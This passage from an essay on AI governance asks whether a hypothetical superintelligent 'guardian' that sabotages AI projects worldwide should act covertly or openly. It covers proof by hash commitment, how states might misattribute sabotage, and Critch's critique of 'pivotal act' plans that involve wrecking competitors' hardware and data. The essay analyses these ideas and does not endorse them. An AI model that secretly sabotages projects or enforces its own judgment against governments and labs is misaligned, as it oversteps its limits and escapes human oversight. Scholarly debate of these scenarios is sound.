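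If the guardian operated openly, a government whose project failed would know that the guardian might have caused it. The guardian could also publish its rules. A government that knew which projects the guardian stops, and could see which ones it spares, would have a reason to follow the rules, which a secret saboteur can't provide. Governments would also have no need to imprison engineers for failures the guardian caused.

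Governments would have to believe the announcement first, and they know that claims of responsibility can be false. In 2016, Russian agencies invented a lone Romanian hacker to take credit for their own hacking. American officers have faked evidence of a nonhuman power to hide their own weapons. In the 1980s, the Journal reports, an Air Force colonel gave doctored photographs of flying saucers to the owner of a bar near Area 51, a secret test site in Nevada, to draw attention away from stealth fighters. For decades, some new commanders of highly secret programs received a false briefing about an antigravity craft. Hundreds of people received it, and many never learned that it was fake. A foreign intelligence service aware of this history might well think a guardian's announcement was a cover story for a new American weapon.

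The guardian could prove that it had known about a failure in advance. It would write down which project was going to fail, when and how, then run the text through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. Nobody could feasibly find another text with the same code. The guardian would publish only the code before the failure and the text afterward, so that anyone could repeat the calculation and check the match. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, would stop others from making claims in its name. But the prediction would prove only that its author had known about the failure in advance, as a rival planning sabotage also would.

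The guardian would therefore also have to show that it wasn't one state's weapon. It would have been built in some country, and other governments would suspect that its builders still controlled it. Tegmark calls this possibility the Enslaved God, a superintelligence that humans confine and use for good or ill. Beijing couldn't tell an American Enslaved God pretending to be a Benevolent Dictator from a real one. If the guardian stopped its makers' projects as firmly as everybody else's, that would be some evidence of independence, but weaker than it seems, because a country that secretly controlled a superintelligence could sacrifice its lesser AI projects and lose little.

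The suspicion might also be correct. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, argues that the first AIs able to match people at most intellectual work will probably follow their makers' orders. If the makers wanted to stop everyone else, such an AI would have to break into existing projects, sabotage them and then watch for new ones. Herd warns that this could fail or escalate to nuclear conflict, and that governments would be more willing to try it and more likely to cause a war. He hopes the first people to control such an AI will declare a global moratorium, use the AI to enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the AI's benefits widely enough to win over other governments, "at least on paper". Sharing the benefits may matter more than declaring the moratorium, because a government might accept a guardian it didn't trust if the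 arrangement made its people richer and restricted its rivals equally.

An open guardian also gives frightened governments something to attack. Its computers might be in another country, so attacking the guardian could easily mean attacking a rival. Nuclear-armed states would also worry that an AI that can enter any laboratory might be able to enter their command systems, and Acton fears that leaders who expect to lose those systems may use their weapons while they can. The guardian could promise to leave the systems alone, but nobody could check. A hidden guardian would face the same reaction if governments discovered it, without having had the chance to explain itself first.

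Saboteurs could hide behind an open guardian as well. Once everybody knew that it stopped projects, a state that had wrecked its rival's training run could blame the guardian, much as Russia took advantage of North Korea's reputation in 2018. To prevent this, the guardian would have to claim responsibility for every project it stopped and deny stopping any others. Suppose that after a failure a government sees a 60 percent chance that the guardian was responsible, a 20 percent chance that the rival was and a 20 percent chance of an accident. Suppose it also believes that the guardian claims responsibility for 99 of every 100 projects it stops. If no claim arrives, the probability that the guardian was responsible falls to 1.5 percent, and the probabilities of sabotage by the rival and of an accident rise to 49 percent each. The guardian's silence would help expose a guilty rival, but it would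 also make an innocent one look worse after an ordinary accident.

### Plans to build a guardian

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has a different objection, about the people who would build such a machine. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he criticizes the view that the first company to develop safe artificial general intelligence should use it to shut down every other AI project by force. His examples of force include destroying competitors' data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, running AI-generated media campaigns to close them down, and threatening any of these.

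Critch argues that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. The company has to hire people who will accept a hostile attitude toward everyone else. Other institutions stop wanting to work with it, and its own staff begin to distrust one another. If the company builds a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use that system quickly, before competitors can defend themselves. Competitors also hear of the plan when people change jobs. They then fear for their property and even their safety, and take more risks to win. In a later post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he adds that other laboratories would fear a mistake that destroyed the world, and would try to "get there first" with their own version.

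Both kinds of guardian are open to this objection if a company or government builds them on purpose, but it is probably worse for the hidden kind. Until a hidden guardian is superintelligent, its staff would have to keep the project secret, possibly for years, and any of them could resign, talk or spy for somebody else. If a rival government learned of the plan, it would know that somebody in the other country intended to wreck its AI projects, and it would have someone to blame for every later accident. The objection is much weaker against a guardian that nobody planned, or one that already exists and can't be outrun.

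Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to forcibly disable computer hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI has escaped onto the internet, but that AI companies shouldn't plan to do it themselves. He thinks they should instead demonstrate dangerous capabilities to influential outsiders who are not yet worried, to win support for regulation. One reader replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan", since people usually favor drastic action because they see no way to persuade bodies such as the United Nations to care.

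Another reader saw a trade-off between technical and political ability. The more a plan has of one, the less it needs of the other, though any realistic plan needs some of both. The hidden guardian relies almost entirely on technical ability, because it can't ask anyone for help. An open guardian could manage with less, because governments that accepted it could close some dangerous projects themselves.

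### Telling only the heads of government

A guardian might also reveal itself only to the leaders of the rival powers. It could contact them at the same time, prove its abilities with a sealed prediction of a harmless event, and afterward tell them privately about each project it stopped. The leaders would then not need to blame each other, and each could tell the public that the failure was an accident, as Iran did when its rocket exploded in 2019.

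The arrangement would work only if each leader knew that the other had received the same message. A president who knew about the guardian could still expect retaliation from a rival who didn't. The two leaders could confirm the message with each other over a hotline, but a rival's AI could also imitate a voice claiming to be a superintelligence. If investigators reported clear signs of interference and the generals asked for a response, a president who refused and couldn't say why would look weak or disloyal. Each successor would also have to hear about the guardian and believe it. The engineers would still be blamed for the failures unless their leader protected them without explanation.

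The guardian could stay hidden and speak up only when one state was about to retaliate against the other. A claim of responsibility at that point would look like an excuse, because it would come just when the accused state needed one. The guardian could anonymously publish a sealed code before every stop and open only the ones it needed, which would prove that it had written the claim before the accusation. A single sealed text could also name failures in both countries that neither had told the other about. Each leader could check the part about their own country, but would have to take the other's word for the rest.
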